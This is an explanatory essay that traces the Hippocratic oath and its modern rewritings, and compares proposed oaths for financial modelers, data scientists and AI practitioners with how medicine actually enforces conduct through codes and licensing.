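# Hippocratic oaths for AI practitioners, data scientists and financial modelers

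## What the doctors' oath says and how medicine enforces its rules

A Hippocratic oath for technologists is a solemn promise, based on the one many doctors swear, that people who build financial models, data systems or artificial intelligence (AI) would make about how they use their skills. The idea gained ground after the financial crisis of 2008. Emanuel Derman and Paul Wilmott, both specialists in mathematical finance, published a Modelers' Hippocratic Oath in 2009. In 2018, data scientists drafted their own oaths, and Microsoft and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni applied the idea to AI. An Oxford Oath for AI Practitioners followed in 2025–26. The public may well approve. In Green's (2024) *Public perceptions of the Hippocratic Oath in the U.K. 2023*, 82% of 106 British adults said that graduate scientists and researchers should also take an oath to behave ethically.

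Doctors generally swear an oath, and bad ones generally lose the right to practise, but the connection between the two is much weaker than it looks.

### The ancient oath and Lasagna's rewriting

The Hippocratic Oath is a short Greek text, probably from the fourth century BCE. It is named after Hippocrates, the most famous physician of ancient Greece, but nobody knows who wrote it. In *The Hippocratic Oath*, Michael North's 2002 translation, the new physician calls on Apollo, three other healing deities and all the gods and goddesses to witness a series of promises.

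The first and longest part concerns teachers and resembles the rules of a guild. The physician promises to honour his teacher as he does his parents, support him in need, and teach his children without charge if they want to learn. He also promises to pass his knowledge on only to his own sons, his teacher's sons and students who have sworn the same oath.

The next promises concern patients. The physician will prescribe diets for their benefit and do them no harm or injustice. He will give no one a lethal drug, even on request, and no woman a pessary to cause an abortion. He will enter houses only for the good of the sick, seduce nobody there, free or slave, and keep private whatever he sees or hears. He will practise his craft in purity and leave surgery to those trained in it, even when the patient is suffering from stones. The surgical clause amounts to a promise to stay within one's competence,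 though it looks odd now.

At the end of the oath, the physician asks that all men respect him for all time if he keeps it, and that the opposite happen if he breaks it. The oath sets no penalty other than this disgrace, which it leaves to the gods and the people around him to impose.

Louis Lasagna, an American pharmacologist, wrote the best-known modern version. In 1964 he argued in a magazine article that the oath needed updating and called for a worldwide competition to rewrite it, according to Tufts CSDD, the drug-development research centre he later founded. Many American medical students now recite his own entry. Lasagna was then at Johns Hopkins, where he spent 16 years from 1954, according to James Lind Library's *Louis Lasagna*. He joined Tufts University only in 1984, though reprints often describe him as a dean there.

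PBS's *The Hippocratic Oath Today* includes both the ancient oath and Lasagna's modern version. Lasagna kept the duties to share knowledge and to work for the benefit of the sick, the promise of privacy and the closing hope of a respected life. He dropped the gods, the support for teachers and their families, and the bans on surgery and abortion. He replaced the flat refusal to supply a lethal drug with an admission that a doctor may have the power to take a life and must face it with humility. He also cut the curse on doctors who break the oath, so they forfeit at most the hope of a respected life.

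His additions are mostly about judgement and manner. The doctor promises to avoid both "overtreatment and therapeutic nihilism" (giving up on treatment altogether), to say "I know not" without shame, to call in colleagues with other skills, to prefer prevention to cure, and to remember that the patient behind a fever chart is a person with a family and an income. The doctor also has obligations to society.

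Lasagna's text contains no plain promise to do no harm, the most famous idea associated with the oath. The closest it comes is a warning against overtreatment and an undertaking to tread carefully in matters of life and death. Oaths based on Lasagna's wording, such as Etzioni's draft for AI, therefore start without that promise.

### How common the oath is

The near-universal use of oaths in medical schools is recent. Gamble (2019) reports that in the earliest North American survey, from 1928, only 14 of the 74 schools that replied (19%) gave an oath, though PBS puts the 1928 figure at 24% of American schools. Today nearly all US medical school graduations include a public promise of some kind, according to *The solemn truth about medical oaths* from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC).

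Medical students' oaths vary widely. The fullest recent survey covered 150 of the 153 medical schools in the United States and Canada in 2014 and 2015. According to BioEdge's *Promises to keep* (2025), 54.7% of the oaths were variants of the ancient one, while 14.9% of schools used only oaths written by students, a practice that no school followed in 1989. Steven Scheinman, who reviewed 105 oaths for a separate study, told the AAMC that no element appeared in all of them. Four of the old themes did appear in most: confidentiality, avoiding harm, respect for teachers and the integrity of the profession. In *Med Schools Are Over Their Politics Fever*, Satel (2026) informally checked recent ceremonies and found that new students at Penn State recited Lasagna's oath, while those at Emory recited a nearly complete version of the ancient oath that left out Apollo.

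The practice has been growing in Britain too. Green (2017), in *Use of the Hippocratic or other professional oaths in UK medical schools*, wrote to all 32 schools and heard back from 27. Nineteen required an oath at graduation and three more invited students to take one; twenty years earlier, about half of British schools had used one. Of the nineteen, eight had their own variant, seven used the Declaration of Geneva, which the World Medical Association drafted in 1948 after the crimes of Nazi doctors, and only one used Lasagna's text unaltered. Seven deans said the oath marks the passage from student to professional, seven cited tradition, and five mentioned values that affect patient care.

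Doctors have complained that the ceremony is hollow. PBS quotes a physician, David Graham, who wrote in a medical journal in 2000 that many modern oaths have a bland air of "best wishes" about them. PBS also reports that fewer than half of the oaths in use require swearers to be accountable for keeping the pledge.

### "First, do no harm"

In the ancient Hippocratic oath, the physician promises to do patients no harm, but this is one promise in a list, and the text does not rank it above the duty to benefit them. The phrase "first, do no harm", which many people take to be the oath's central rule, does not appear in it.

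A closer match is in the *Epidemics*, another of the Greek medical works attributed to Hippocrates. Harvard Health's *First, do no harm* quotes a translation in which the physician is to have two objects in view, "to do good or to do no harm". An editor's note in the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Letters to the Editor* translates the phrase as "to help, or at least do no harm", and cites the scholar Jonsen for the point that the Greek has no equivalent of "first". If anything, helping comes first and avoiding harm is the fallback. Galen, a physician of the Roman period, wrote that he had at first thought this advice beneath Hippocrates, but changed his mind after watching colleagues injure patients with badly timed bleeding, baths and wine.

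The Latin tag, *primum non nocere*, has a separate history, and the standard account was wrong for some years. In 2005 the pharmacologist Cedric Smith traced the phrase to a book of about 1860 by Thomas Inman, who credited the seventeenth-century English physician Thomas Sydenham. In *Do no harm*, Morris, who had far more digitised books to search, found no good evidence that Sydenham ever used it. He did find many doctors using it well before Inman, the earliest being the French surgeon Alexis Boyer in 1814. Morris also found a likely model for the wording in Lactantius, a Christian author who wrote around 310, in a discussion of justice, that the first thing is to do no harm and the next is to do good. Morris suspects that Lactantius had the *Epidemics* in mind, which is plausible given how widely Lactantius read, though no document proves it.

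*Primum succurrere; first hasten to help* (Longo and Armitage, 2025) suggests that the maxim may have spread by word of mouth from Auguste François Chomel's teaching in Paris, and *Medical Maxims*, a journal note of 1874, credits Chomel with a version of it. Chomel may have helped to spread the saying, but Boyer had already printed it as "the first precept of the art", which suggests that he expected readers to recognise it.

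Boyer used the phrase in a chapter on cataract surgery to warn against operating too early, when the operation was likely to do more damage than the cataract. In 1838 another French surgeon, Charles Deval, invoked it against operating on patients who still had one good eye. Both men performed eye surgery themselves, and they meant the maxim as a rule about when to operate, not as a reason to give up surgery.

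Taken literally, "do no harm" would have stopped doctors from practicing. A surgeon's incision injures the patient, since it cuts healthy skin, bleeds, hurts and can become infected. Harvard Health makes the same point about lesser procedures, noting that a mammogram may lead to a needless biopsy and even a blood test leaves a bruise. Longo and Armitage conclude that the only way to be sure of doing no harm is to do nothing. The incision is acceptable because the surgeon expects it to do that same patient more good than harm, and because the patient, knowing the risks, has agreed to it.

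Medical ethicists call the underlying idea the principle of non-maleficence and treat it as one consideration among several. *Teaching seven principles for public health ethics*, which follows Beauchamp and Childress's influential account, gives every principle equal weight at the start and allows any of them to be outweighed in a particular case. One of its examples is a ban on smoking in public places, which may harm some individual smokers but prevents greater harm overall. The people harmed are not always the people who benefit, and nobody asks each smoker for consent. Much software resembles the smoking ban more than it resembles surgery, where the patient who takes the risk also stands to benefit and usually consents.

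The maxim "first, do no harm" offers limited guidance even in treating patients. Harvard Health notes that when a patient has back pain of unknown cause, a doctor often can't tell in advance which test or treatment will do harm. Weighing risk against benefit is sound advice, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each.

### Oath, code and licence

People often confuse oaths, codes of ethics and licences when they talk about doctors' ethics. An oath is a solemn personal promise about future conduct, made before witnesses or in writing. A code of ethics is a written set of rules that an organisation issues for its members, whether or not they swear to it. A licence is legal permission to practise an occupation, and the body that grants it can take it away.

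In Britain, the oath is separate from the code and the licence. Medical schools administer the oath, if they use one, at graduation. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, writes the code, *Good medical practice*, and issues licences. Green found in the 2024 study that doctors don't have to take the Hippocratic Oath to get a licence and that the GMC holds no data on who has taken it. The 36-page code doesn't contain the words "oath" or "ethics". Even so, 88% of patients in the same small survey believed that their regular doctor had sworn the oath, and 86% believed it of the last hospital doctor they saw.

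The University of Cambridge was one of the few schools without an oath in Green's 2017 survey. Its graduating medical students instead affirm the GMC's list of a doctor's duties, so they at least promise to follow the rules the regulator will judge them by.

### From complaint to loss of licence

*Our fitness to practise processes* (January 2025 edition), a GMC guide for doctors, describes what happens after the GMC receives a complaint, such as a patient's claim that a doctor lied about a test result.

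GMC staff first triage the complaint by asking whether it raises a question about the doctor's ability to practise safely or about public confidence in doctors. They look for a significant departure from *Good medical practice*, through misconduct or poor performance, but a criminal conviction or serious ill health can also bring a doctor before the regulator. If the facts are unclear, staff may make a limited first enquiry before deciding. They don't normally pursue events more than five years old.

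If the complaint passes, the GMC opens a full investigation. It tells the doctor and the employer, invites the doctor to comment, and gathers medical records, witness statements and expert reports. A tribunal can restrict the doctor's work or suspend the doctor during the investigation if waiting would be dangerous.

Two case examiners, one a doctor and one not, then read the evidence. They can close the case, issue a warning, agree "undertakings" with the doctor (such as retraining or working under supervision), or send the case to a hearing.

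The Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service, which operates separately from the GMC, holds the hearing in public unless it concerns the doctor's health. A tribunal of medical and non-medical members decides whether the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired. If it is, the tribunal can set conditions on the doctor's work, suspend the doctor, or erase the doctor's name from the medical register. The doctor has 28 days to appeal to a court. After erasure, the GMC automatically withdraws the licence, and the person cannot work as a doctor in the UK for at least five years.

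Few complaints reach a tribunal. In 2025 the GMC assessed 13,465 concerns and closed 12,146 because they fell short of the legal threshold for a full investigation. Case examiners decided 679 cases and sent 184 to a tribunal. Tribunals heard 160 cases, found impairment in 124, suspended 68 doctors and struck off 48, from a register of 410,566. These figures count decisions made within the year, so the stages do not track the same doctors. More than 90% of the tribunal cases involved misconduct, criminal convictions or both. The system is large and slow, and it depends on people coming forward, since most enquiries begin with a member of the public. American regulators also receive many complaints. The Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025* lists 9,707 in a single year.

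The GMC's authority comes from the UK's Medical Act 1983, which requires it to investigate when a doctor's fitness to practise may be impaired and, where appropriate, to refer the case to a tribunal (GMC, *Concerns about fitness to practise*, 2026). The oath has no part in the procedure. Doctors face the same tribunal whether or not they swore one, and the charge is a breach of the code or the law.

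Medicine enforces some rules that many modern oaths leave out, such as the ban on sexual contact with patients. The ancient oath forbids such contact, but PBS cites a 1993 survey of 150 North American medical schools in which only 3% of the modern oaths did. Some British oaths also omit it, yet the GMC lists a sexual relationship with a patient among the serious concerns that may go beyond the first stage of its process, and a tribunal can end a doctor's career over it.

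## Oaths for financial modelers and data scientists

Derman and Wilmott dated their oath 7 January 2009, less than four months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. It closes *The Financial Modelers’ Manifesto*, a two-page essay that jokingly borrows its first and last lines from Marx and Engels. According to the biographies in Risk Management (2009), an actuaries' newsletter that reprinted the essay, Derman directed Columbia University's master's programme in financial engineering and ran risk management at an investment firm, and Wilmott owned a popular website for "quants". Quants are the mathematically trained staff who build models for banks and funds.

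The "Financial Modelers' Manifesto" criticizes finance for copying the style of physics without its method. Physicists can repeat an experiment until a false law fails, but nobody can rerun a market, and prices depend on how people expect other people to feel. A financial model therefore turns guesses about the future into a price today. The manifesto recommends asking how wrong a model is likely to be, and how useful it is despite that. It still supports using models, and it praises the Black-Scholes formula, which prices options (contracts that give the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price), because a trader can see what the formula leaves out and adjust for it.

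The oath has five promises.

1. The modeler will remember that he or she did not make the world and that the world "doesn't satisfy my equations". This is a reminder, with no action attached.
2. The modeler will use models boldly to estimate value, but will not be overly impressed by mathematics. Boldness is part of the promise, so a timid modeler breaks it too.
3. The modeler will never sacrifice reality for elegance without explaining why. Simplifying is fine, provided the modeler gives a reason.
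4. The modeler will not give users false comfort about a model's accuracy, and will make its assumptions and oversights explicit. Of the five, an outsider could check this one most easily, by reading what the modeler wrote down.
5. The modeler understands that the work may have enormous effects on society and the economy, many of them beyond his or her comprehension.

Only the promises about elegance and false comfort require the modeler to disclose anything. The last promise is the only one that mentions society, and a modeler can keep it by understanding the danger, without changing the work. The oath includes no promise to avoid harm, turn down a project or put the public before an employer. Despite its name, it has more in common with the "I know not" of Lasagna's oath than with anything in the ancient Hippocratic oath.

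### One number for a pool of mortgages

The manifesto's example of bad modeling is the collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, the notes for a Cambridge course, Chiodo (2026) explains how CDOs work. A bank pools many loans, such as mortgages, and sells claims on the pool in layers, or tranches. When borrowers default, the bottom tranche takes the first losses and the top tranche takes the last, so the top tranche is safe unless many borrowers default at once. The likelihood of that depends on how the defaults are related. Derman and Wilmott object that modelers reduced the complex relationships among thousands of mortgages to a single number, the default correlation, which a trader entered to get a price.

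A small pool shows how much depends on that number. Take 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and an investor who loses money only if more than 20 of them default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is the binomial sum

P(more than 20 defaults) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100 − k), for k from 21 to 100,

which comes to about 2 in 100 million. Now suppose that all the loans default together or not at all, because a single event, such as a fall in house prices, decides the fate of every one. The chance of a loss is then 5%, more than two million times higher. The pool averages five defaults in both cases, so an investor who looks only at the average can't tell the two apart.

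Real mortgages fall somewhere in between. The usual model is the one-factor Gaussian copula, which David Li presented in 2000. It assumes that each borrower's finances depend partly on the general economy and partly on individual circumstances, and the correlation sets how much the economy matters. Nobody can observe the correlation directly, yet for the pool above, raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the investor about four times as likely to lose money, with the chance of loss rising from roughly 0.6% to about 2.5%.

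Li's model was popular partly because a computer could solve it quickly. Chiodo writes that its assumptions held roughly in calm markets but broke down in falling ones, because it treated rare defaults as nearly unrelated, even for two houses on the same street. Banks' mathematicians would try several ways of dividing a pool into tranches, compute the risk of each tranche, send the results to the rating agencies and look for the division that sold for the most. Financial institutions eventually wrote off $420 billion of the $621 billion of CDOs issued by 2007.

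Only two of the oath's five promises would have required a modeler to disclose anything. The promise about false comfort would have required telling users which correlation the price assumed, how weak the evidence for it was, and what would happen to the top tranche if the true correlation was higher. The promise about elegance would have required explaining why the model used a single correlation, which was largely for convenience.

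I doubt that candour of this kind would have stopped the trade, and the wording of the oath is part of the reason.

The modeler owes disclosure to "the people who use my model", who on a trading desk are colleagues who profit from the sale. The pension fund that buys the tranche is not clearly one of these users, and the family with a mortgage it can't afford certainly isn't. Modelers also can't disclose flaws they haven't noticed, and Chiodo thinks that many did not understand the mortgages or the model well enough to use it safely.

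Users may also ignore a model's stated assumptions. Black and Scholes set out theirs, including that prices always fluctuate at the same rate, but many traders in the 1980s used the formula in all conditions. Chiodo blames this for the crash of October 1987, when US shares lost about a fifth of their value in a day, though that explanation is probably too simple.

### Many admirers, no known swearers

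Actuaries reprinted the oath within the year, and the journalist Scott Patterson ended a book on quantitative hedge funds with the manifesto. *A Quantitative Analysis Manifesto?* (2010), a blog post from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, adapted the oath for scholars who study war with statistics. In this partly joking version, the scholar promises not to disguise judgements as numbers without admitting that the aim was to get tenure, and concedes that few infantry squad leaders have studied statistics, though they probably know more about war than the scholar does.

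Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who became the best-known advocate of an oath for data scientists, took the oath more seriously. In *Emanuel Derman’s Models.Behaving.Badly* (2011), on her blog mathbabe, she wrote that all data scientists should be asked to sign it, since financial modelers are just data scientists in one lucrative field. One reader replied that the oath was already taped to an office door. Another, Johann Hibschman, had modeled mortgage prepayments through the 2008 crisis. He recalled that for a long stretch his best answer was that credit conditions were unlike anything in the recent data. He had not sworn the oath, but that answer comes close to keeping its promise about false comfort.

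None of these admirers names a bank, regulator or university that made its modelers take the oath (Dutch law later required a different one of bankers). A similar effort gives some idea of what voluntary signing can achieve. In 2002 the researcher Jean-Pierre Brans proposed an "Oath of Prometheus" for operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. By 2009 only 75 researchers had signed, according to Müller, Chiodo and Franklin (2022), in *A Hippocratic Oath for Mathematicians?*

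In *Do financial modellers need a Hippocratic Oath?*, Orrell (2016) called an oath a first step but thought it unlikely to fix the financial system, and suggested that malpractice suits might do more. He also cited Yaron Hollander, a transport forecaster who wanted an oath for his own field. Hollander reasoned that people who are affected by a specialist's work but can't challenge it are in the position of a doctor's patients, and this reasoning applies to modelers generally.

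### The National Academies' oath

In 2018 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, drafted an oath for data scientists while working out how universities should teach the subject. The first version appeared in its interim report, *Envisioning the Data Science Discipline* (2018), and a revised version appeared in an appendix to its final report, *Data Science for Undergraduates* (2018).

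The committee followed Lasagna's text almost line by line, as a comparison on the teachers' blog Teach Data Science shows. Much like Lasagna's doctor, the data scientist promises to respect predecessors, share knowledge, admit ignorance, call in colleagues and protect privacy. "The benefit of the sick" becomes the benefit of society. The committee also strengthened Lasagna's claim that warmth and sympathy *may* outweigh the surgeon's knife, writing that candour and compassion *should* outweigh an algorithm's precision.

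Most of the new material concerns unfairness. The data scientist promises to remember that data, like the fever chart in Lasagna's oath, represent real people, and that the work may lead to inequality, poverty and "disparities due to algorithmic bias". In place of Lasagna's line about prevention, the data scientist promises to personalise where appropriate but always to look for a path to fair treatment. Teach Data Science thought this substitution didn't work. A bigger weakness is that the oath only commits the data scientist to looking for a path to fair treatment.

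The first draft of the oath warned against "data-fishing", which means searching a dataset until some pattern turns up by chance. The final text warns against misrepresenting data and results, which is easier to follow but omits the only statistical malpractice the oath had named. The first draft also ended with the joy of helping "those who seek my help". The committee rightly changed this to people who can benefit from the work, since most people in a dataset never asked for help.

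The committee hoped the oath would inspire data scientists to do no harm to the people their work affects. Yet those who take it don't promise to do no harm. They only acknowledge that they may have the power to do it. This omission comes from Lasagna's oath, which the committee adapted.

Its other, modest aims were to convey the gravity of decisions based on data and to provoke discussion. It called both its own oath and the doctors' oath necessary but not sufficient. The oath has provoked some discussion, at least in classrooms. *Ethics & Do No Harm*, a University of Guelph course text, prints it with questions for students about whether it is sufficient and what they would change. The profession has not adopted it, and the textbook chapter *Data science ethics* notes that data scientists have no official oath.

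### An oath that starts from the people in the data

In February 2018, people mostly from industry and universities met to draft ethical principles for data science. In *A Hippocratic Oath for Data Science* (2018), Virginia Eubanks found the results ambitious but vague. For her book *Automating Inequality*, she had interviewed families who dealt with automated public services, and they told her that these tools worsened bias and violated their rights. She agreed that practitioners should lead the writing of their own ethical code, but argued that they could also learn from the people targeted by the most punitive systems.

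Her Oath of Digital Non-Harm keeps little of Lasagna's oath beyond its opening. Swearers promise to treat people as experts in their own lives and to build tools that remove obstacles between them and the resources they need. They will not use technical knowledge to deepen disadvantages created by racism, class prejudice and other forms of oppression, and they will not collect data for its own sake or keep it just because they can. Informed consent must always take priority over design convenience, and no system may overturn an established legal right of the poor.

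These promises are more specific than the Academies' ones, and an outsider could check some of them. For example, a lawyer can say whether a benefits system removes a right to appeal, and an auditor can find data that nobody needs. The promise about consent also brings back a principle that surgeons take for granted and the other two oaths omit. But it leaves a loophole, because an agency that wants to screen benefit claimants without asking them could claim that the screening is necessary, not just convenient.

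In Tom Upchurch's *To work for society, data scientists need a hippocratic oath with teeth* (2018), an interview for WIRED UK, O'Neil described a statistician with a doctorate who had built an algorithm to predict which prisoners in one US state would reoffend. He told her that he would never use race, but he did sometimes use zip codes because they made the predictions much more accurate. A zip code can stand in for race in American cities, where people of different races often live in different neighbourhoods. Nobody at the prison system had discussed with him which attributes were acceptable, and he felt no responsibility for the consequences because others decided how to use the algorithm.

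Derman and Wilmott's oath would require him to tell the prison system about the zip codes and what they might stand for, but he could then keep using them. The Academies' oath would also require him to consider the unequal effects and look for a fairer method, and its line about compassion and precision would give him a reason to drop the zip codes. Eubanks's oath would require him to drop them if they deepened a disadvantage that racism had created, no matter how much accuracy he lost.

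### The argument among mathematicians

By 2018 O'Neil had come to doubt that an oath would be enough on its own. She told Upchurch that data scientists work for corporations and "get fired if they don't do what the corporations tell them to do". She still wanted an oath, mainly to stop data scientists believing that technical ability gives them wisdom, and to make them consult people who understand the setting. But she had refused to sign any of the pledges people sent her because, in her view, they all dodged responsibility and none was specific about violations of people's rights. Mannell, Fordyce and Jethani (2023), in *Oaths and the ethics of automated data*, likewise judge the proposal a severely limited form of data ethics.

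O'Neil preferred a procedure that starts with an "ethical matrix", which she adapted from the bioethicist Ben Mepham. The matrix lists everyone an algorithm affects in the rows and their concerns in the columns. For the prison algorithm, a judge fears releasing someone dangerous, while a defendant fears punishment for a crime they were never going to commit. Outside auditors would then test whether the algorithm does better than the human process it replaces, for whom it fails most often, and whether it works for society as a whole. A regulator modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration would enforce the tests with penalties large enough to threaten a company's existence.

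As O'Neil pointed out, she had a commercial interest in this because she had founded an auditing company. She has continued with the approach. She now supplies statistical evidence for lawsuits against large technology companies, according to the Super Data Science Podcast's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O'Neil*.

Hannah Fry, a mathematician at University College London, revived the call for an oath in 2019. She said that medical students learn about ethics from their first day, whereas in mathematics it is "a bolt-on at best". Mitchell and Ross replied that August in The Conversation. They wrote that sentencing algorithms recommend jail too often for minorities because minorities are overrepresented in the prison records used to train the algorithms. An oath might have helped the designers, they said, but teaching them about biased samples might have been enough.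 They argued that degree courses have limited room, so universities should give priority to data literacy, which the public needs too. They also favoured publishing the code of algorithms so that others could check it, and expected regulation to become necessary.

Data literacy would certainly have helped the people who trusted a single default correlation. It would have done less for the prison statistician, who knew more statistics than almost anyone and chose accuracy anyway. Chiodo's primer describes a different failure. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, British modelers assumed that keeping visitors out would shield care homes, and overlooked the agency staff who carried the virus between homes. Ian Hall, one of the modelers, later said that plenty of people could have told them this if they had asked. Asked why they had thought the homes were shielded, he answered, "We never checked."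 The promise to say "I know not" and call in others, which the Academies took from Lasagna, fits this case better than a statistics course does.

Müller and colleagues went through Lasagna's oath clause by clause to test whether it suits mathematicians. The opening covenant does not, because a doctor makes it with a profession and its accrediting body. Mathematics as a whole has no such body, and its graduates become programmers, analysts and much else. The duty to the patient is harder still to adapt. A doctor meets the patient, who can ask questions or refuse treatment, but a mathematician who builds a credit score may never meet the borrower. The employer, the lender and the borrower also want different things. The duty to share knowledge needs an exception too, because publishing some results in cryptography could endanger systems that people rely on.

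They conclude that the doctors' oath is an easily remembered summary of a much larger system of training, standards and discipline, and that mathematicians have no such system. They would start with ethics courses, mission statements at universities and companies, and an international code of ethics. They would also have professional societies investigate complaints and publish their findings, which might deter misconduct even without legal force.

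Chiodo restated the case in October 2026, calling an oath "necessary, but not sufficient". He suggests that doctors may swear an oath because they are already ethical, rather than become ethical by swearing it. He therefore argues that mathematicians should build the training and the rules first, and that an oath would be "a natural final step" in a generation or two.

The order makes sense, but it doesn't fit well with the word "necessary". British doctors can get a licence without swearing an oath, and regulators still strike them off. Mathematics has its own example in actuaries, who calculate insurance risks. In the mid-nineteenth century some new life insurers made extravagant promises, collected premiums for years and then went broke. Parliament responded with strict regulation and left much of it to the actuaries themselves, who now have licences, compulsory training and a disciplinary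 system. Müller and colleagues describe all this without mentioning an oath.

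## Oaths for AI practitioners from Microsoft, Etzioni and Oxford

Microsoft's *The Future Computed*, published in January 2018, is a short book about AI and society. In the foreword, Brad Smith, the company's president, and Harry Shum, then the head of its AI research, call it "a safe bet" that programmers will one day have to study ethics. They sound less sure about a Hippocratic oath for coders, like the one doctors take, saying only, "That could make sense." The book does not draft an oath or return to the subject. Smith and Shum's blog post launching the book, also titled *The Future Computed*, does not mention the oath.

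The book relies on six principles instead. AI systems should be fair, reliable and safe, private and secure, inclusive, transparent, and accountable. The first five describe the systems, and only accountability applies directly to the people who design and deploy them.

One of the book's examples suggests why a company might prefer standards for systems to promises from people. A research system for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital had learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. They survived more often because they got faster and more thorough care, but the system might have recommended not admitting them. A promise of good intentions would not have exposed the mistake, since the builders presumably had good intentions already. Someone who understood the patients had to examine what the system had learned.

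Smith and Shum also reject the view that principles and good practice make law unnecessary. They call it "unrealistic and even misguided", because some people will always use a new technology to do harm, just as criminals used the post and the telegraph for fraud. But Microsoft advised governments to let principles and good practice develop before writing new rules, and to rely on existing negligence law when AI injures someone. An oath for coders fits this sequence, since it would bind Microsoft's employees but not the company itself.

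Smith went further in his speeches that year. According to Microsoft's *Technology, ethics and the law*, he said in Singapore that "we have started to call for" a Hippocratic oath for coders, under which designers would ensure that AI does no harm, and that students around the world were drafting versions of it. But he also said that if the world agrees on ethics and does nothing else, "only ethical people will design AI systems ethically". He repeated the argument in Hong Kong in July, saying that only "a new generation of laws" could make ethical AI a requirement for everyone, according to Microsoft's *5 takeaways from Brad Smith’s speech at the RISE conference*. His argument seems right, because the people most willing to take a voluntary oath probably need it least.

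### Etzioni's rewriting of Lasagna

Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, wrote an oath for AI practitioners after coming across the idea in the Microsoft book, which did not include a text. He published it on the technology site TechCrunch in March 2018. *Everything Is Not Terminator* (Weaver, 2020) reprinted it alongside Lasagna's medical oath, which makes Etzioni's borrowing from Lasagna easy to trace.

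| Subject | Lasagna's doctor | Etzioni's AI practitioner |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessors | Respects earlier physicians and shares knowledge | Does the same for scientists and engineers |
| Benefit | Helps the sick, avoiding overtreatment and therapeutic nihilism | Helps humanity, avoiding over-optimism and uninformed pessimism |
| Art and science | Accepts that sympathy may outweigh the knife or the drug | Accepts that human concerns outweigh technological ones |
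| Ignorance | Says "I know not" and calls in colleagues | Makes no such promise |
| Privacy | Keeps patients' problems from the world | Keeps personal data given to AI systems from the world |
| Life and death | Is humble about the power to take a life and does not play God | Is humble about AI's power to take a life, and does not let the technology play God either |
| The person | Treats a human being, not a fever chart | Deals with human beings, not zeros and ones |
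| Prevention | Prevents disease | Promises that "my AI" will prevent harm |
| Society | Has obligations to all fellow human beings | Has the same obligations |
| Reward | Hopes for a respected life | Expresses no such hope |
| Fairness | Makes no such promise | Considers effects on bias and inequality |
| Replacing people | Makes no such promise | Promises that "my AI" will collaborate with people and not supplant them |

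Several of the changes weaken the original. One replaces overtreatment, which a colleague could spot in a patient's notes, with over-optimism, a state of mind. A researcher can be over-optimistic for an entire career without doing anything that others could call a breach.

Etzioni's oath also shifts responsibility from the practitioner to the AI. Lasagna's doctor admits that it may be "within my power to take a life", but in Etzioni's version the AI has that power. After the opening line, the oath has ten clauses. Eight bind the practitioner, and the other two begin "My AI will". Software can't swear an oath, so the practitioner is presumably promising to build it to behave this way. One engineer among hundreds can't guarantee that, especially once customers adapt the product. Even the eight clauses about the practitioner are mild, since three are promises to remember something and one is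 to consider something.

Etzioni's privacy clause doesn't carry over very well from medicine to AI. Patients choose what to tell their doctors, who have a duty to keep it confidential. But many people whose data train an AI system never chose to share it with the developers. Etzioni's clause covers revealing personal data to the world, so it doesn't clearly stop developers from collecting data without asking. The consent clause in Eubanks's oath for data scientists was meant to stop that.

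The worst omission from Etzioni's oath is the promise to say "I know not" and call in colleagues, which the National Academies kept in their oath that year. A programmer on the pneumonia system who had sworn to do this would have had a reason to ask a lung doctor why asthma seemed to protect people.

One of the two new clauses is much stricter than the other. On fairness, Etzioni names a specific fault, the "blind extrapolation from past data to future predictions", which describes the problem with many sentencing algorithms, but the swearer only has to consider it. The other clause is a promise that AI will not supplant people. Taken literally, it would rule out driverless taxis and much of what the industry sells. Etzioni almost certainly did not mean to ban automation, but he wrote no exception for it.

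He wanted an oath because he thought responsibility over life and death, once concentrated in doctors' hands, now fell increasingly on the people who build AI software. He also thought AI would amplify the problems of privacy, profiling and manipulation that earlier technologies had created. He suggested that universities require students to recite the oath before they graduate, which would at least make them aware of those problems before their first job. In 2017 and 2018 he also published articles in favour of regulating AI, so he evidently did not expect the oath to replace law.

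### Calls for plainer promises

The first reactions came shortly after Google's staff learned that the company was helping Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, to identify objects in drone footage, and after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. In VentureBeat's *For the sake of us all, AI practitioners need a Hippocratic oath*, Khari Johnson welcomed Etzioni's attempt but wanted something blunter, such as "don't make AI that kills people". Johnson also suggested promising to engage with the community that the work affects, and hoped that research institutes and industry groups would agree on the basics.

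Weaver, a technology lawyer, thought that parts of Etzioni's draft still read as if they were meant for doctors. He wrote ten promises, each about "my work", so that developers would take ownership of what they build while seeing it as separate from themselves. Developers promise to put people ahead of technical achievement, to reduce harmful effects and to remember that personal information should be used only for purposes its owners have agreed to. They also promise to understand how their work functions "in all ways" and to be able to explain any particular output.

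Few people who build modern AI could honestly make Weaver's promise. Microsoft had already conceded in its book that deep neural networks, which learn patterns from data, typically produce nothing that helps people understand those patterns. Phillip Laplante, a professor of software engineering, had proposed a similar promise in 2004. Under his oath, programmers would adopt no tool that they did not fully understand. Laplante's oath also begins with a promise to do no harm, but this refers to harming the software.

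Weaver proposed making an oath binding through employers, because AI developers do not all attend one kind of school, as doctors do. Employers would require new staff to take the oath and would include it in the employee handbook. Handbook terms typically become conditions of employment, so the oath would be enforceable between the employee and the employer.

But the employer may be the one asking for the harmful product, and the people it harms would have no obvious claim under someone else's employment contract. Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, reports that a Fordham law professor argues for nearly the reverse, an ethics code that would empower developers to resist pressure for profit. Weaver himself had found that The Academy.ai, a school in Barcelona, required its AI students to sign a contract that included a promise to "disobey unjust requests".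 Neither Etzioni's oath nor Weaver's contains any duty to disobey.

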